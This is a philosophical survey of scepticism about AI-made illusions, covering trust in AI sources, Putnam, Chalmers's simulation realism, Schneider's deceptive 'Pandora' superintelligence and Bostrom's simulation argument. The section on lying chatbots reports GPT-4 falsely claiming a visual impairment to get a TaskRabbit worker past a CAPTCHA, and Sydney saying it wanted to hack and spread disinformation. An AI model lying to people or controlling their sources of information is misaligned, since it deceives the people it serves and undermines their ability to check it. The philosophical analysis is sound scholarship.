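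Asking more questions doesn't help if the AI supplies all the answers. It might produce a long list of predictions it got right, but the list is no better than Roxanne's record of her gauge unless someone checks it against another source. A second copy of the same model isn't an independent check either. It does help to ask the AI something you can check without it, such as the date of a letter in your own drawer. But a correct answer shows only that the AI is reliable about matters like that one, since a deceiver could tell the truth about everything you can check.

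A source can, however, provide good evidence against itself. If an AI gives two incompatible answers to the same question, we can tell without a second source that at least one is wrong. What we see can also give us reason to distrust our sight, as with the ticker tape in Pryor's example and the green electronic mountains in the film that Chalmers recalls. Passing a test like this gives reason to trust the source only if the source might have failed, and a dream machine that never made mistakes would always pass.

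### Trust without evidence

Nobody can check every source before using it, so people must either trust something without evidence or believe nothing. The philosopher Crispin Wright thinks such trust can be rational. In *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007), he sides with White against Pryor and argues that seeing a hand supports the belief that there is a hand only if one is already entitled to assume that there is a world for experience to reveal. Moore's proof fails, in Wright's view, because Moore needed that assumption before his hands could count as evidence for it.

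Wright thinks people are allowed to make the assumption even though they have no evidence for it, and he calls this permission an entitlement. In 2004, he argued that every inquiry takes something for granted, and that anyone who tried to check it would have to rely on another assumption that was no more secure. People may therefore rely on such an assumption if they have no good reason to think it false. For example, a chemist who weighs a powder assumes that she isn't dreaming. To prove it, she would need a test, and she would have to assume that she hadn't dreamt the test.

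An entitlement gives people permission to rely on an assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption any more likely to be true. A starving castaway may be rational to eat strange berries, because he will die if he doesn't, but his hunger is no evidence that they are safe. Critics of Wright add that the risk extends to beliefs that depend on the assumption. If I trust without evidence that no machine is deceiving me, and my belief in the orange is no better supported than that trust, then that belief also seems to be partly a gamble.

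People's entitlement to trust their senses doesn't depend on deception being technically difficult. They could keep it after the dream machine was built, as long as they had no good reason to think they were in it. If they learned that half the town was connected, they would lose that entitlement and need evidence that their experiences were real. They would have trouble finding any that the machine couldn't have produced.

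Wright's argument doesn't give people a similar entitlement to trust an AI either, at least at present. Someone who doubts a chatbot can check what it says without relying on it, by looking at a book, asking a neighbour or going outside. Because she can investigate its reliability, she isn't entitled to take it for granted.

She could lose those alternatives gradually, without anyone touching her brain. If an AI came to choose her news, answer her letters, summarise her books and speak for her neighbours, every check she tried would pass through it. She would then depend on the AI much as everyone depends on their senses, and by Wright's conditions she might be entitled to trust it, provided she had no reason to be suspicious. But an AI that controlled everything she read and heard could also keep any such reason from her.

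## Would a world made by an AI be an illusion?

Some philosophers answer scepticism by arguing that a person who had always lived in an artificial world would be right that she has hands and that it is raining, so an AI could make a whole world without deceiving the people who grew up in it. Chalmers (2018) calls such replies "veridicalist" because they count most of the inhabitants' beliefs as true, and lists Hilary Putnam among the philosophers who suggested one. Most of the replies described earlier, by contrast, accept that someone in an artificial world would be wrong about nearly everything around her.

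### Putnam's argument

Putnam's argument depends on a theory about how words get their meaning, which he had illustrated in 1975 with a story about two planets. Suppose a planet is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound that looks just like H₂O. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knows what the liquids consist of, a man on Earth points to a glass and says "That is water". His double on the other planet says the same, and the same things are going on in his brain. Putnam held that they are talking about different liquids, because each man's word refers to the kind of liquid that he and his neighbours have been using it for.

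Philosophers call the general view content externalism. It holds that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's surroundings as well as on what happens inside the head.

In 1981, Putnam applied this to a brain that has spent its entire existence in a vat, tended by machinery that came about by chance. It has never seen a tree or talked to anyone who has. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* presents it, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

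1. A word can refer to a kind of thing only if its user has had some causal contact with that kind of thing, or with things in terms of which the user could describe it.
2. The brain has never had the right sort of contact with brains or vats.
3. So its words "brain" and "vat" don't refer to brains and vats. If they refer to anything, it is to brains and vats "in the image", or to the parts of the program that produce those images.
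4. So when it says "I am a brain in a vat", it says at most that it is a brain in the image, which is false.
5. If someone who isn't in a vat says the sentence, that is false too.
6. So the sentence is false whoever says it.

Kraft (2020) defends step 2 in *Brains in a Vat and Memory*. The brain sits in a vat and a computer causes all its experiences, but Kraft argues that reference requires a different kind of contact. English speakers learned the word "vat" by seeing vats and talking about them, and no vat played that part in how the brain learned the word.

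Putnam compared the sentence to "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone says it. Other people may one day correctly say that the speaker doesn't exist, and outsiders could likewise correctly say that the brain is in a vat.

Critics object that this argument proves only that my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true. To conclude that I am not in a vat, I also need the premise that the sentence is true only if I am not in a vat. Anthony Brueckner pointed out in 1986 that I can't take this seemingly trivial premise for granted. If I don't know whether I'm in a vat, I don't know which language I speak, and in the vat's language the sentence would mean something else.

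David Christensen replied in 1993 that I don't need to know which language I'm speaking to know that, in my own language, "brain" refers to brains. But if that is trivially true, it should also hold on the supposition that I am in a vat, and then step 3 is wrong. Someone who suspends all her beliefs about her surroundings therefore seems unable to accept both Christensen's claim and step 3.

Putnam didn't ask anyone to suspend all their beliefs. He called his reasoning neither empirical nor a priori, and thought that a sceptic who talks of computers and nerve impulses takes those ideas from the ordinary picture of the world. That objection seems fair, but it mainly helps people who already trust that picture.

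Even a sound version of the argument might bring little comfort. Thomas Nagel replied that if the brain can't think the truth about its situation, then perhaps he can't think the truth about his own, because he lacks the concepts. "If this doesn't qualify as skepticism, I don't know what does," he wrote. Some externalists answer that we can't make sense of truths so alien to us. But we can state the worry without describing those truths, as the fear that something enormously important to us is true and we have no way to refer to it.

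Putnam's theory may also not apply to every word. "Water" refers to whatever liquid the speaker's community has dealt with, but "computer" may mean anything that carries out computations. If so, someone who has lived in a simulation since birth could wonder whether a computer was producing everything around her, and the answer would be yes.

### Moving someone who already has a language

Suppose an AI removed a woman's brain last night and connected it to a simulation. She learned the word "tree" by climbing trees, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word would still refer to real trees for at least several days after the move. She is therefore mistaken when she says that there is a tree outside, but she would be correct if she said "I am a brain in a vat". Putnam's argument thus does not rule out that someone was recently put in a vat, which is the only way a future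 AI could do this to people now alive.

Kraft thinks ordinary evidence protects people instead. Last year nobody could keep a human brain alive outside a body for long enough, or connect electrodes to it on a large scale. It would have been very expensive, and nobody had a reason to choose him. Kidnappers would also have had to pick his lock silently, keep his dog from barking, and carry him off without the neighbours calling the police.

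This is good evidence today. The woman in the vat has the same evidence, because she collected it before she was moved. But a superintelligence would weaken most of it. It might invent the missing methods and make them cheap. If it took the whole town, there would be no need to explain why it chose her. It also wouldn't have to silence a dog if people walked into the clinic by choice, expecting something else.

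Kraft also describes a version that removes the evidence. Aliens on an overcrowded planet hold a lottery. They alter all the losers' factual memories, then connect their brains to a computer that supplies the experiences of someone on Earth. A loser may seem to remember scans of a grey brain in two halves that weighs about three pounds, although real brains might be blue, have eight parts and weigh twenty pounds. His words still refer to what they did before, because the aliens changed his memories without replacing them, so he can think, correctly, that he is a brain in a vat. Kraft concludes that Putnam underestimated how easily a sceptic can adjust the scenario.

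The lottery is a good answer to Putnam, because a sceptic only needs to describe something possible. It is less useful for judging what an AI could do to living people, since nobody knows how to rewrite a single chosen memory, let alone all of them.

If words refer to what their users deal with, after thirty years in the simulation the woman's word "tree" might gradually have come to refer to simulated trees. Her belief that there is a tree outside her window would then be true, even though nothing outside it had changed and nobody had told her about the simulation. She would still be wrong to think it was the same kind of thing as the tree she climbed as a girl. So an externalist can say that the deception shrinks over time, but not that it ends.

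### A digital spoon

Chalmers's own veridicalist reply depends more on what physical things are than on how words get their meaning. His view, simulation realism, is that objects in a simulation are real digital objects, so lifelong inhabitants are right about most everyday matters. In *The Matrix*, a boy tells the hero that there is no spoon. Chalmers says in his 2022 book *Reality+* that the boy should have said there is a spoon, a digital one. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers identifies three premises his case rests on.

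One argument that a simulated world would not be an illusion is that if we are in a simulation, somebody created our world and it consists of bits, but neither fact would make tables unreal. People who believe that God created the world still believe that tables are real. And if physicists found that the smallest known particles are made of bits, they would have learned what tables consist of, and nobody would conclude that tables don't exist.

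Another premise is that "photons are whatever play the photon role". Physicists identify photons by what they do, such as carrying light from a lamp to an eye. If digital processes do all of this in our world, they are photons.

His third premise is that physical theories describe structure. They set out how quantities such as mass and charge relate to one another and to what we observe, but leave open what has those relations. Similarly, if a chess set is missing a rook, a bottle top can take its place and capture a bishop just as the rook could. A simulation that reproduces every relation in our physical theories would therefore make those theories true.

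This reasoning applies to what Chalmers calls a perfect simulation, in which the computer reproduces a whole universe very faithfully. A program that drew only what somebody was looking at would contain much less structure. If a simulated oak had no rings until someone cut it down, it would have bark and leaves but not the history a botanist believes it has. The more an AI left out to save computing, the fewer of the inhabitants' beliefs Chalmers could count as true.

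### Is distance in a computer real distance?

The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that simulation realism gets space wrong. He thinks that when you look across a room, your experience makes you directly aware of spatial properties such as distance and shape. A brain in a vat has the same experience and attributes the same properties to things around it. But nothing in the computer is arranged in space the way the brain's experience presents it, so the brain is wrong about nearly everything it sees.

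Chalmers agrees that something in the experience would be false, but thinks our ordinary experience is already false in the same way. An apple looks as if a simple quality of redness covers its skin, and a room looks as if it sits in a fixed space that is the same for every observer. He calls this the "Edenic" content of experience, after the garden of Eden. Science has found no such quality on apples, and in relativity, lengths depend on how the observer is moving. Yet apples are red and the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, because ordinary beliefs are about whatever properties play the roles of colour and height.

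According to Chalmers, space plays three roles. Things move through it continuously, they affect nearby things more than distant ones, and things a certain distance away tend to cause experiences of that distance. Digital relations in a simulation would play all three roles, so he counts them as spatial relations.

Horgan accepts a two-level account of colour but rejects one for space, because he thinks that space as we experience it really exists and that the word "space" can't refer to digital relations. Chalmers finds it unclear where that restriction comes from.

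Christopher Peacocke describes a case that makes the restriction look more reasonable. He imagines a flat world of sounds in which each sound affects only others close to it in pitch. Sounds can move gradually up and down in pitch as well as across the plane. Pitch behaves like a third dimension, but it isn't one. Chalmers asks us to suppose that pitch also causes our experience of depth, and always has. He thinks we would say we had discovered what depth is. He concedes that the answer is less clear if pitch causes no spatial experience.

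The answer depends on how much something can differ from what people took space to be and still count as space. Relativity changed our idea of distance, but we still measure it with rulers. A simulation is a bigger change, since a computer might store the records of two touching atoms in different buildings. But some physicists think that space emerges from something that isn't spatial, and if they are right, we will still say that people have heights. That makes Chalmers's reply fairly strong, at least for people who have never known any other space.

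Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, examines what words for kinds of things mean and concludes that Chalmers's account does not help against scepticism, though it may be attractive in other ways.

### Other people

A digital mother might not have a mind, even if a digital table may be a real table. Grace Helton argues in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat* that simulation realism can't give us knowledge of other minds, even combined with the view that a mind is defined by what it does. Simulation realism would then preserve much less of our knowledge than we would hope, because so many of our beliefs about the world are about other people.

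Chalmers accepts much of this. He thinks the right structure is enough to make something a table but not to make it conscious, so he can't rule out by reasoning alone that the people around him are "zombies", beings that behave as we do but experience nothing. A simulator might prefer zombies, because they could need less computing power and wouldn't suffer. He believes that an exact functional copy of a person would be conscious, but he is less sure about systems that only behave like people, such as more sophisticated language models.

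In *Chalmers v Chalmers*, Daniel Stoljar claims that Chalmers can't consistently hold both structuralism about the physical world and dualism about the mind. Chalmers replies in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies* that the two views, as philosophers usually understand them, don't even appear to conflict.

Helton thinks that for many people, social knowledge is worth more than most other knowledge. Chalmers suggests that the absence of other minds would be a greater loss than the loss of knowledge. Someone whose children have minds, but who believes it for a bad reason, is much better off than someone whose children have none. If an AI gave a woman a perfect house and a family that acted normally but had no minds, she might be right about everything in the house but wrong about whether her family had minds, which mattered most to her.

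### Pandora's world

In *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider grants that simulated worlds are real but argues that they can still be illusions. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that wants to deceive. Pandora builds a world as unlike her own as possible, with invented laws of nature, a fake history and a made-up religion, and fills it with AIs that spread disinformation on its internet.

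Schneider thinks Chalmers's argument shifts between two meanings of "real". Pandora's world is real in the sense that it exists, whether it consists of bits or particles, but not in the sense that it is what it seems. For her, a world is illusory when somebody malevolent designed it to deceive on a large scale. Climate models and simulations of particle collisions leave out a great deal, but they aren't illusory, because their makers try to be accurate.

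She then argues that such a world is "a serious epistemic threat", meaning a sceptical scenario that is likely, or at least not so remote that we can dismiss it as fiction. She doesn't claim that we probably live in one, and says the chance may be below ten per cent.

That figure assumes that the simulation argument gives us good reason to think we are sims. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that we are sims, and accepted Schneider's 10% figure, would put the chance that we are sims in an illusory world at 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. Schneider also writes at one point that the simulation argument makes it more likely than not that we are "deceived", but by her own account it would show only that we are simulated.

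She next argues that the simulator would be a superintelligent AI, reasoning partly from physics. If space and time emerge from quantum entanglement, a linkage between particles that holds across vast distances, then she thinks only a quantum computer could run our universe. She argues that such a machine would have to outperform humans in every respect, and so would be a superintelligence. This doesn't follow, because a computer can far exceed people at calculation without being intelligent. A weather service's computer does calculations that no meteorologist could finish in a lifetime, yet it has little or no intelligence.

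Schneider has a better argument from astronomy. Many planets that could support life are far older than Earth, so any civilisations there may be millions or billions of years ahead of us. She suspects that the most advanced of them have merged with their AIs or given way to them, since software can be copied, backed up and improved. She admits that she is generalising from one civilisation, ours, but replies that it is the only example we have. Chalmers finds it quite plausible that a simulator would be an AI, and this seems plausible even without the astronomy, because the program would be so hard to write.

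A more serious problem with both arguments is that they use our physics and astronomy to work out who built the simulation. If Pandora invented our physical laws and history, she also invented the old planets. Schneider even suggests that an architect might choose needlessly complicated quantum laws to fool us, in which case we couldn't use those laws to infer what the architect's computer is like.

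Chalmers makes a similar objection about Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains that some physical theories predict will form by chance. Anyone who concludes that they are a Boltzmann brain has to give up the science that led them to think so. Schneider could reply that she only needs to claim that if our science is right, it suggests that deceptive simulations are possible, and then we can't be sure that our science is right. That is a reason for some doubt, but we can't use it to work out how much.

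### From lying chatbots to lying worlds

Schneider argues that the simulator might be deceptive, using AI systems from 2019 to 2023 as evidence. She cites Sydney, a chatbot personality that had what looked like breakdowns and said it wanted to hack computers and spread disinformation. (She attributes it to ChatGPT, but Sydney was Microsoft's Bing chatbot.) In a safety test, GPT-4 got a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 told him it had a visual impairment. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek run by OpenAI, two teams of AIs stockpiled objects to gain an advantage.

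Only the TaskRabbit case is clearly deception. The hide-and-seek teams collected useful objects to win a game. Sydney was erratic, which if anything makes it a poor model for Pandora, since a machine that had breakdowns would have trouble keeping a universe consistent.

The GPT-4 case shows that an AI may say something false when that helps it reach a goal. But GPT-4 lied to get past an obstacle and had no further use for the lie once the obstacle was gone. Pandora deceives for the sake of deceiving, and uses enormous resources to do it. To argue from GPT-4 to Pandora, Schneider would need a reason why an AI that can build worlds would gain by deceiving the people in them. Scientists really run the kind of simulations she calls accurate, which is some evidence that a simulator would want accuracy too.

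Her general point about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is stronger. Developers don't fully understand how their models reach decisions, and more capable models might deceive in more complex ways. Chalmers replies that an AI able to run a universe would be far more advanced than today's systems, and that we can reasonably hope it would have made progress on bias and misinformation. That hope isn't evidence either, because an AI may become more capable of telling the truth without becoming more likely to do so.

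Chalmers concedes that Schneider "has observation on her side", because our world is full of bias and misinformation. But people would lie for money and votes whether or not an AI had built their world, so their lies are very weak evidence for Pandora over an ordinary universe.

So Schneider shows that a deceptive AI simulator is conceivable in some detail and not obviously impossible. But her evidence doesn't support any particular figure, including one near ten per cent.

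### How much could Pandora make people believe?

Chalmers's main answer is that Pandora would find it harder than she expects to deceive everyone about everything. If the machines in *The Matrix* meant to make people falsely believe that there are tables, they failed, because on his view there are tables. A machine that thought there were none would be "making a philosophical mistake".

The fake laws don't deceive people either, he argues. When physicists in Pandora's world work out how objects fall, their beliefs are about the world they live in, where objects do fall that way. They know nothing about the laws of the world outside, but not knowing those laws isn't the same as having false beliefs about them. They would be wrong only if they thought the same laws held outside.

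Chalmers distinguishes global scepticism, the view that we might be deceived about almost everything, from local scepticism about particular matters. *Reality+* mainly attacked the global kind. He agrees that a simulation could contain plenty of local illusions, produced by the same means as in ordinary life, such as forged documents and false reports. But he has no clear picture of how a simulator could deceive people about everything without tampering directly with their minds. He admits that if any given belief might be based on misinformation, scepticism remains a danger, though a limited one.

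This answer works better for invented physical laws than for invented history. Suppose Pandora started her world in 1900, complete with ruins and old books. Its people would be right about their tables and about objects falling, but wrong about Caesar, the Black Death, the dinosaurs and who wrote their old books. In a small simulation, they would also have false beliefs about distant cities and the people in them. These errors are all local by Chalmers's standard, because people's beliefs about their tables would still be true. But local errors can include much of what a person would mind being wrong about.

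Pandora's people are also likely to believe that nobody designed their world to mislead them. That belief would be false no matter how solid their tables were. Chalmers can still say that they know a great deal, but they would be badly mistaken about why their world is as it is.

He and Schneider disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. He says he accepts her conclusion if she means only partly illusory worlds. If an AI moved a living person into such a world next year, neither of them would have to say that this person was right about her surroundings.

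### A paradise without thoughts

All of these philosophers assume that people in an artificial world would have thoughts, whether true or false. But some influential views about what thinking is imply that if the world were accommodating enough, people in it might eventually have no thoughts at all.

A sceptic following Descartes imagines a man who has just come into being in a void, where a demon feeds him the experience of a fire and a dressing gown. We assume that he falsely believes he is sitting by a fire, and we worry that we might be like him. A reply associated with the philosopher James Conant is that the man has no beliefs. His state is too cut off from any world to be *about* a fire, so he is not deceived. Putnam allowed that a brain in a vat might mean something by its words, but on this account nothing in the man's mind means anything.

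The reply needs a supporting theory of thought, and two philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh have offered suitable ones. Robert Brandom holds that having beliefs means taking part in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. If I say that a shirt is olive, I commit myself to its being green and lose the right to call it red, and other people hold me to that. On his view, a creature that nobody could ever correct would have no such commitments, and so no beliefs.

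John McDowell holds that thought depends on successful perception and action. You can mistakenly see two lines as different lengths only because you can also see lengths correctly. A mistake is a failed use of an ability, and something that could never succeed wouldn't have that ability. Success and mistakes both depend on a creature coping with its surroundings, as a frog does when it catches flies and avoids turtles.

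Some AI enthusiasts hope for a future in which each person has a personal Matrix. Holly Elmore, a critic of current AI research, has described a conversation with an AI engineer who expected this to happen. Each Matrix would include simulated versions of the user's friends and family, who would want to do whatever the user wanted.

On Brandom's account, the problem is that these companions never hold the user to anything. If she calls the olive shirt red, they agree, or the shirt turns red. On McDowell's account, she no longer has surroundings to cope with, because whatever she wants happens. In time, the machine would therefore leave her with no beliefs, perceptions or desires, and so no mind, although it would keep her brain alive. She wouldn't be unhappy, because she wouldn't want or think anything.

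The argument applies only to complete and permanent immersion. Someone who spent her evenings in the simulation and her days at work would still have colleagues to contradict her. McDowell has also suggested that if a brain once had a body, its memories might give it "a tenuous foothold" for a mind, much as people still have thoughts in dreams because they have been awake. That could protect a person, perhaps for a long time, after an AI moved her into the simulation, but it wouldn't protect people born inside.

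One could object that simulated companions are enough company. Neither Brandom's view nor McDowell's rules out a machine having thoughts, so an AI that argued with the user and sometimes refused her could count as someone to reason with. But this creates a problem for the reply to Descartes. If simulated rooms and companions are enough to give the user thoughts, it is hard to see why the demon's room wouldn't give Descartes thoughts too. He would then have false beliefs, and the sceptic's worry would return.

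The two views can be partly combined. Descartes's man has existed for only a moment and encounters nothing that responds to him, whereas a simulated world could be stable and full of people who don't simply do what its inhabitant wants. Such a world might make thought possible, which the demon's void does not. This would depend on how far the world could resist its inhabitant, so one that gave in to his every wish would still fail to support thought.

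One can accept the argument's conclusion or reject the theories behind it. Someone convinced by Conant, Brandom or McDowell has a reason to fear a future that its supporters describe as ideal. Someone else may be more certain that a woman who asks her simulated garden for another sunset wants to see one, and may conclude that the theories are wrong. The theories also imply that two brains could be physically identical inside and only one of them have a mind, which many people who hope for such futures would reject. Doubting the theories seems easier, because we have much the same evidence that the woman has desires as that anyone does. But whoever doubts them for that reason can no longer use them against Descartes's demon.

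## Does the prospect of AI-run simulations make it likely that we are in one?

Philosophers can debate whether a simulated world would be an illusion without any reason to think we live in one. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument is the best-known attempt to give such a reason. Roughly, anyone who expects our descendants to run huge numbers of simulations of people like us should suspect that we are already simulated.

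### Three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has most of the technology that physical laws and its supplies of material and energy allow. Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations, which reproduce the whole mental history of people like its own forebears. *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* argues that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Extinction: almost no civilisation at our level ever becomes posthuman.
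2. Abstention: almost no posthuman civilisation runs many ancestor simulations.
3. Simulation: almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim, so we almost certainly are too.

"Extinction" is convenient shorthand, since a civilisation could also collapse or simply stop advancing. The argument for the three claims rests on a formula for the fraction of people who are sims:

fraction of sims = (p × i × N) / (p × i × N + 1)

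Here p is the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, i is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of such simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The 1 stands for each civilisation's own unsimulated history.

Suppose 1% of civilisations reach maturity (p), 1% of those run simulations (i), and these civilisations run a million each on average (N). Then p × i × N is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 100, and the fraction of sims is 100/101, about 99%. If they run only a thousand each, p × i × N is 0.1, and the fraction is 0.1/1.1, about 9%.

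With the smaller number, most people aren't sims, so the argument depends on N being enormous. Bostrom thinks it would be, because a single planet-sized computer could run an ancestor simulation in a tiny fraction of a second. If interested civilisations ran a trillion each, sims would be the majority unless fewer than about one civilisation in a trillion both matured and took an interest. But N is the number of simulations they would choose to run, and computing power sets only an upper limit.

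The original formula wrongly assumed that a simulated history contains as many people as an average unsimulated one. This could fail if civilisations that run simulations matured quickly, after relatively few people had lived, while the others went on for ages without maturing. In 2011, Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki proposed two corrections, each of which keeps the original conclusion, according to Bostrom's annotated bibliography, *The Simulation Argument*.

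In the example with a million simulations, one civilisation in 10,000 runs them. Suppose each of the others has 10,000 times as many people as the simulating civilisation had before it matured. There are then about 100 million unsimulated people for every million sims, and the fraction of people who are simulated falls from 99% to about 1%. One of the repairs is to assume that civilisations' populations don't differ by an astronomically large factor. That seems reasonable, but it is another assumption about civilisations nobody has observed.

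### From a fraction to a degree of confidence

Even if 99% of people like us are sims, you need another premise to conclude that you should be 99% confident of being one. Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are sims, and nothing about your own experiences makes you more or less likely to be one, your confidence that you are a sim should be x.

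Bostrom compares being a sim to carrying a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect. If 30% of people carry it and you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you do. It doesn't matter that the carriers lead different lives from yours. He also imagines everyone betting on whether they are a sim. If 99% are sims and everyone bets that they are, 99% of people win.

The principle is bland because it covers only uncertainty about which person you are. A rule of treating all unknown possibilities as equally likely would contradict itself. Suppose you know only that a cube's sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the sides are under 1 centimetre is one in two. But the cube's volume is between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and if every volume is equally likely, the chance that the sides are under 1 centimetre is one in eight,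 because the volume would have to be under 1 cubic centimetre.

In 2019 the podcaster Joe Rogan put a popular objection to Bostrom, that we may be early and nobody has made simulated people yet. Bostrom answers that if everyone with experiences like ours guessed that they were early, almost all of them would be wrong. His answer depends on simulated people existing one day. If nobody ever makes them, everyone who guesses that they are early is right, so Rogan's suggestion is most plausible to someone who already expects civilizations to die out before they can make simulated people, or to choose not to.

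If the universe is infinite, it could contain infinitely many sims and infinitely many unsimulated people, and the fraction of people who are sims would then be undefined. Bostrom suggests choosing a point, calculating the fraction within a certain distance of it, and seeing what value that fraction approaches as the distance grows. Cosmologists who believe in an infinite universe need some rule of this kind anyway, because every possible observation happens somewhere in it.

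Bostrom doesn't conclude that we are sims. In 2003 he suggested spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over the three alternatives, and in 2025 he gave the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" without naming a figure. He has noticed that people often accept the argument and say it is obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which one. David Chalmers puts the chance that we are in a simulation at roughly 25%.

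### Starting from trust in science

Descartes set aside every belief he could doubt and asked what could restore them, whereas Bostrom starts by assuming that the world is much as science describes it. He argues that if so, at least one of his three alternatives must be true. Someone can accept this argument and still be confident that they aren't simulated if they expect civilizations like ours to die out before they can run such simulations, or to choose not to run them.

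The two arguments also need different evidence. Descartes's argument only requires that his demon be possible. If one person in a trillion were a sim, nobody could be certain that they weren't that person, but Bostrom agrees that this would be no reason for serious doubt. Bostrom's argument needs sims to be common, so a proof that nobody could make conscious sims would defeat it.

### Can a sim trust the evidence for simulations?

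Starting from science raises the same problem Schneider faced with Pandora. If we are sims, the computers outside might work quite differently from ours, so the conclusion that we are sims seems to undermine the evidence for it.

Bostrom replies that at least one of the three alternatives holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are in one, then the world outside permits simulations and the simulation alternative is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning applies.

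This reply has a gap in each of its two cases. If we are sims, then simulations exist, but it doesn't follow that almost everyone like us is in one, since we might be among only a handful of sims. If we suppose that we aren't in a simulation, we can't then conclude that we probably are. We could conclude only that civilisations like ours die out or choose not to run simulations, or that we are among the rare unsimulated people in a universe with many sims.

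Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, makes a related objection. Bostrom must assume that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computing, because otherwise we have no reason to expect many sims. He must also assume that we have no good evidence about anything that would show we aren't sims, such as whether we have physically real hands. But we seem to know about our hands at least as well as we know what a planet-sized computer could do. Birch thinks we do know that our hands are physically real, in which case the indifference principle doesn't apply to us.

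Some of Birch's readers defended Bostrom with a version of the two conditionals, arguing that either our evidence is sound and his argument works, or our evidence is unsound because we are sims. Birch replies that if our evidence is sound, we are much less likely to be sims, because that evidence includes what we know about our own bodies.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on which of two arguments a person has in mind. In the simpler one, a woman accepts the ordinary account of the world, adds a future full of ancestor simulations, and concludes that she can't tell which person she is, simulated or not. But she can tell, unless some of the simulated people have exactly her experiences. Suppose her mug has an oddly shaped chip, and no record of it will survive. No simulated person her descendants create will see that mug, so on the account she started with, she is the unsimulated woman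 who does.

It seems absurd to rule out being a sim by looking at a mug. But suppose a law allowed only simulations of people with green skin, and everyone expected people to obey it. If the woman looked at her hands and saw that they weren't green, it would seem quite sensible for her to conclude that she wasn't a sim. The reasoning is the same in both cases, so anyone who accepts only one conclusion has to explain the difference.

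The better argument starts from how probable she should have thought various worlds before she had seen anything. One such world might contain one unsimulated twenty-first century and nine simulated ones. A woman with that mug is equally likely to be in any of the ten, since nothing about the mug makes the unsimulated century more likely. Seeing the mug therefore leaves the chance of each at one in ten. If she believes that the world has this form, she should be 90% confident that she is a sim.

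This version answers Birch by giving a reason to doubt one part of the ordinary account and keep the rest. The woman has no special reason to think that her own century is the unsimulated one, but she may still think that a world with nine simulated centuries is likely. The same reasoning undermines her confidence in the green-skin case, because green-skinned people may have simulated her and written the law into her world to mislead her.

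It has difficulties too. Someone has to judge which imagined worlds are alike enough to deserve equal probability, with no agreed rule for doing so. Very large numbers can also overwhelm the evidence. Suppose a world with a trillion simulated copies of our century seems a million times less probable at the outset than an ordinary world with none. It also has a trillion places where the woman's experiences could occur. If every place counts separately, the strange world ends up a million times more probable than the ordinary one, even if all the science she knows implies that simulations are impossible. Bostrom avoids this by not comparing worlds with different numbers of people, but reasoning that goes so wrong there may not be reliable elsewhere.

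### An argument from expected numbers

In *Simulation Expectation*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues for a stronger conclusion than Bostrom's, namely that we are much more likely to be sims than not. He tries to do so without claiming any knowledge of a world outside ours. He starts by supposing that we are not sims. Our science would then describe the unsimulated world, and we could use it to estimate how many sims there will be.

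In his example, there is then a 90% chance that nobody ever makes sims and a 10% chance that there are 100 sims for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of sims to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that the odds of being a sim are at least as high as this expected ratio, provided we have no other relevant evidence. The table shows why.

| Possibility | Relative weight |
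|---|---|
| There are no sims, and I am unsimulated | 9 |
| There are sims, and I am unsimulated | 1 |
| There are sims, and I am one of them | 100 |

The 9 and the 1 come from his initial estimate. The 100 comes from the indifference principle, since there are 100 sims for each unsimulated person. The weights add up to 110, so the chance of being a sim is 100/110, or about 91%. Surprisingly, sims probably wouldn't exist if we were unsimulated.

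The proof is sound, but nobody has to accept the estimate. Someone who learns that she would almost certainly be a sim in a world full of them could become less confident that she is an unsimulated person in such a world. Suppose she keeps the chance that there are sims at 10% and splits it 100 to 1 between being a sim and being unsimulated. She is then 90% confident that there are no sims, 9.9% confident that she is a sim, and 0.1% confident that she is an unsimulated person in a world with sims.

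On these figures, if she supposes that she isn't a sim, she should be almost certain that there are none, and the expected ratio drops from 10 to about 0.11. Thomas's theorem still holds, but with this lower ratio she can be over 90% confident that she isn't a sim. The theorem shows that a high expected ratio would be alarming, but it doesn't settle whether someone who accepts the indifference principle should keep expecting a high ratio.

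Thomas also considers the objection that we know our universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Few simulated worlds would really be like that, because making a small world look vast takes less computing power. Whether we can use this as evidence that we aren't sims depends on the dispute about externalism. Thomas tentatively thinks that it could still be reasonable to give high odds to being a sim, even if we are unsimulated and have evidence that a sim would lack.

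### Boltzmann brains

Counting observers can lead to conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. Some cosmological theories predict that brains formed by chance, called Boltzmann brains, will vastly outnumber brains that evolved. Crawford argued in 2013 that if numbers make us likely to be simulated, they make us even more likely to be Boltzmann brains, so this reasoning must be faulty.

In his bibliography, Bostrom answers that the cosmology may be at fault. He says cosmologists now mostly use the problem as a reason to reject theories that predict too many Boltzmann brains. Similarly, someone who is sure that she isn't a sim can take the simulation argument as a reason to expect extinction or abstention. But it would be strange for her to draw a conclusion about the future of distant civilisations from her confidence about herself.

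The simulation hypothesis is harder to dismiss than the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains. Nearly all Boltzmann brains would fall apart almost at once, so a person who thinks she is one should expect her experience to break down within moments. A sim in a well-run simulation should expect her experience to continue as normal.

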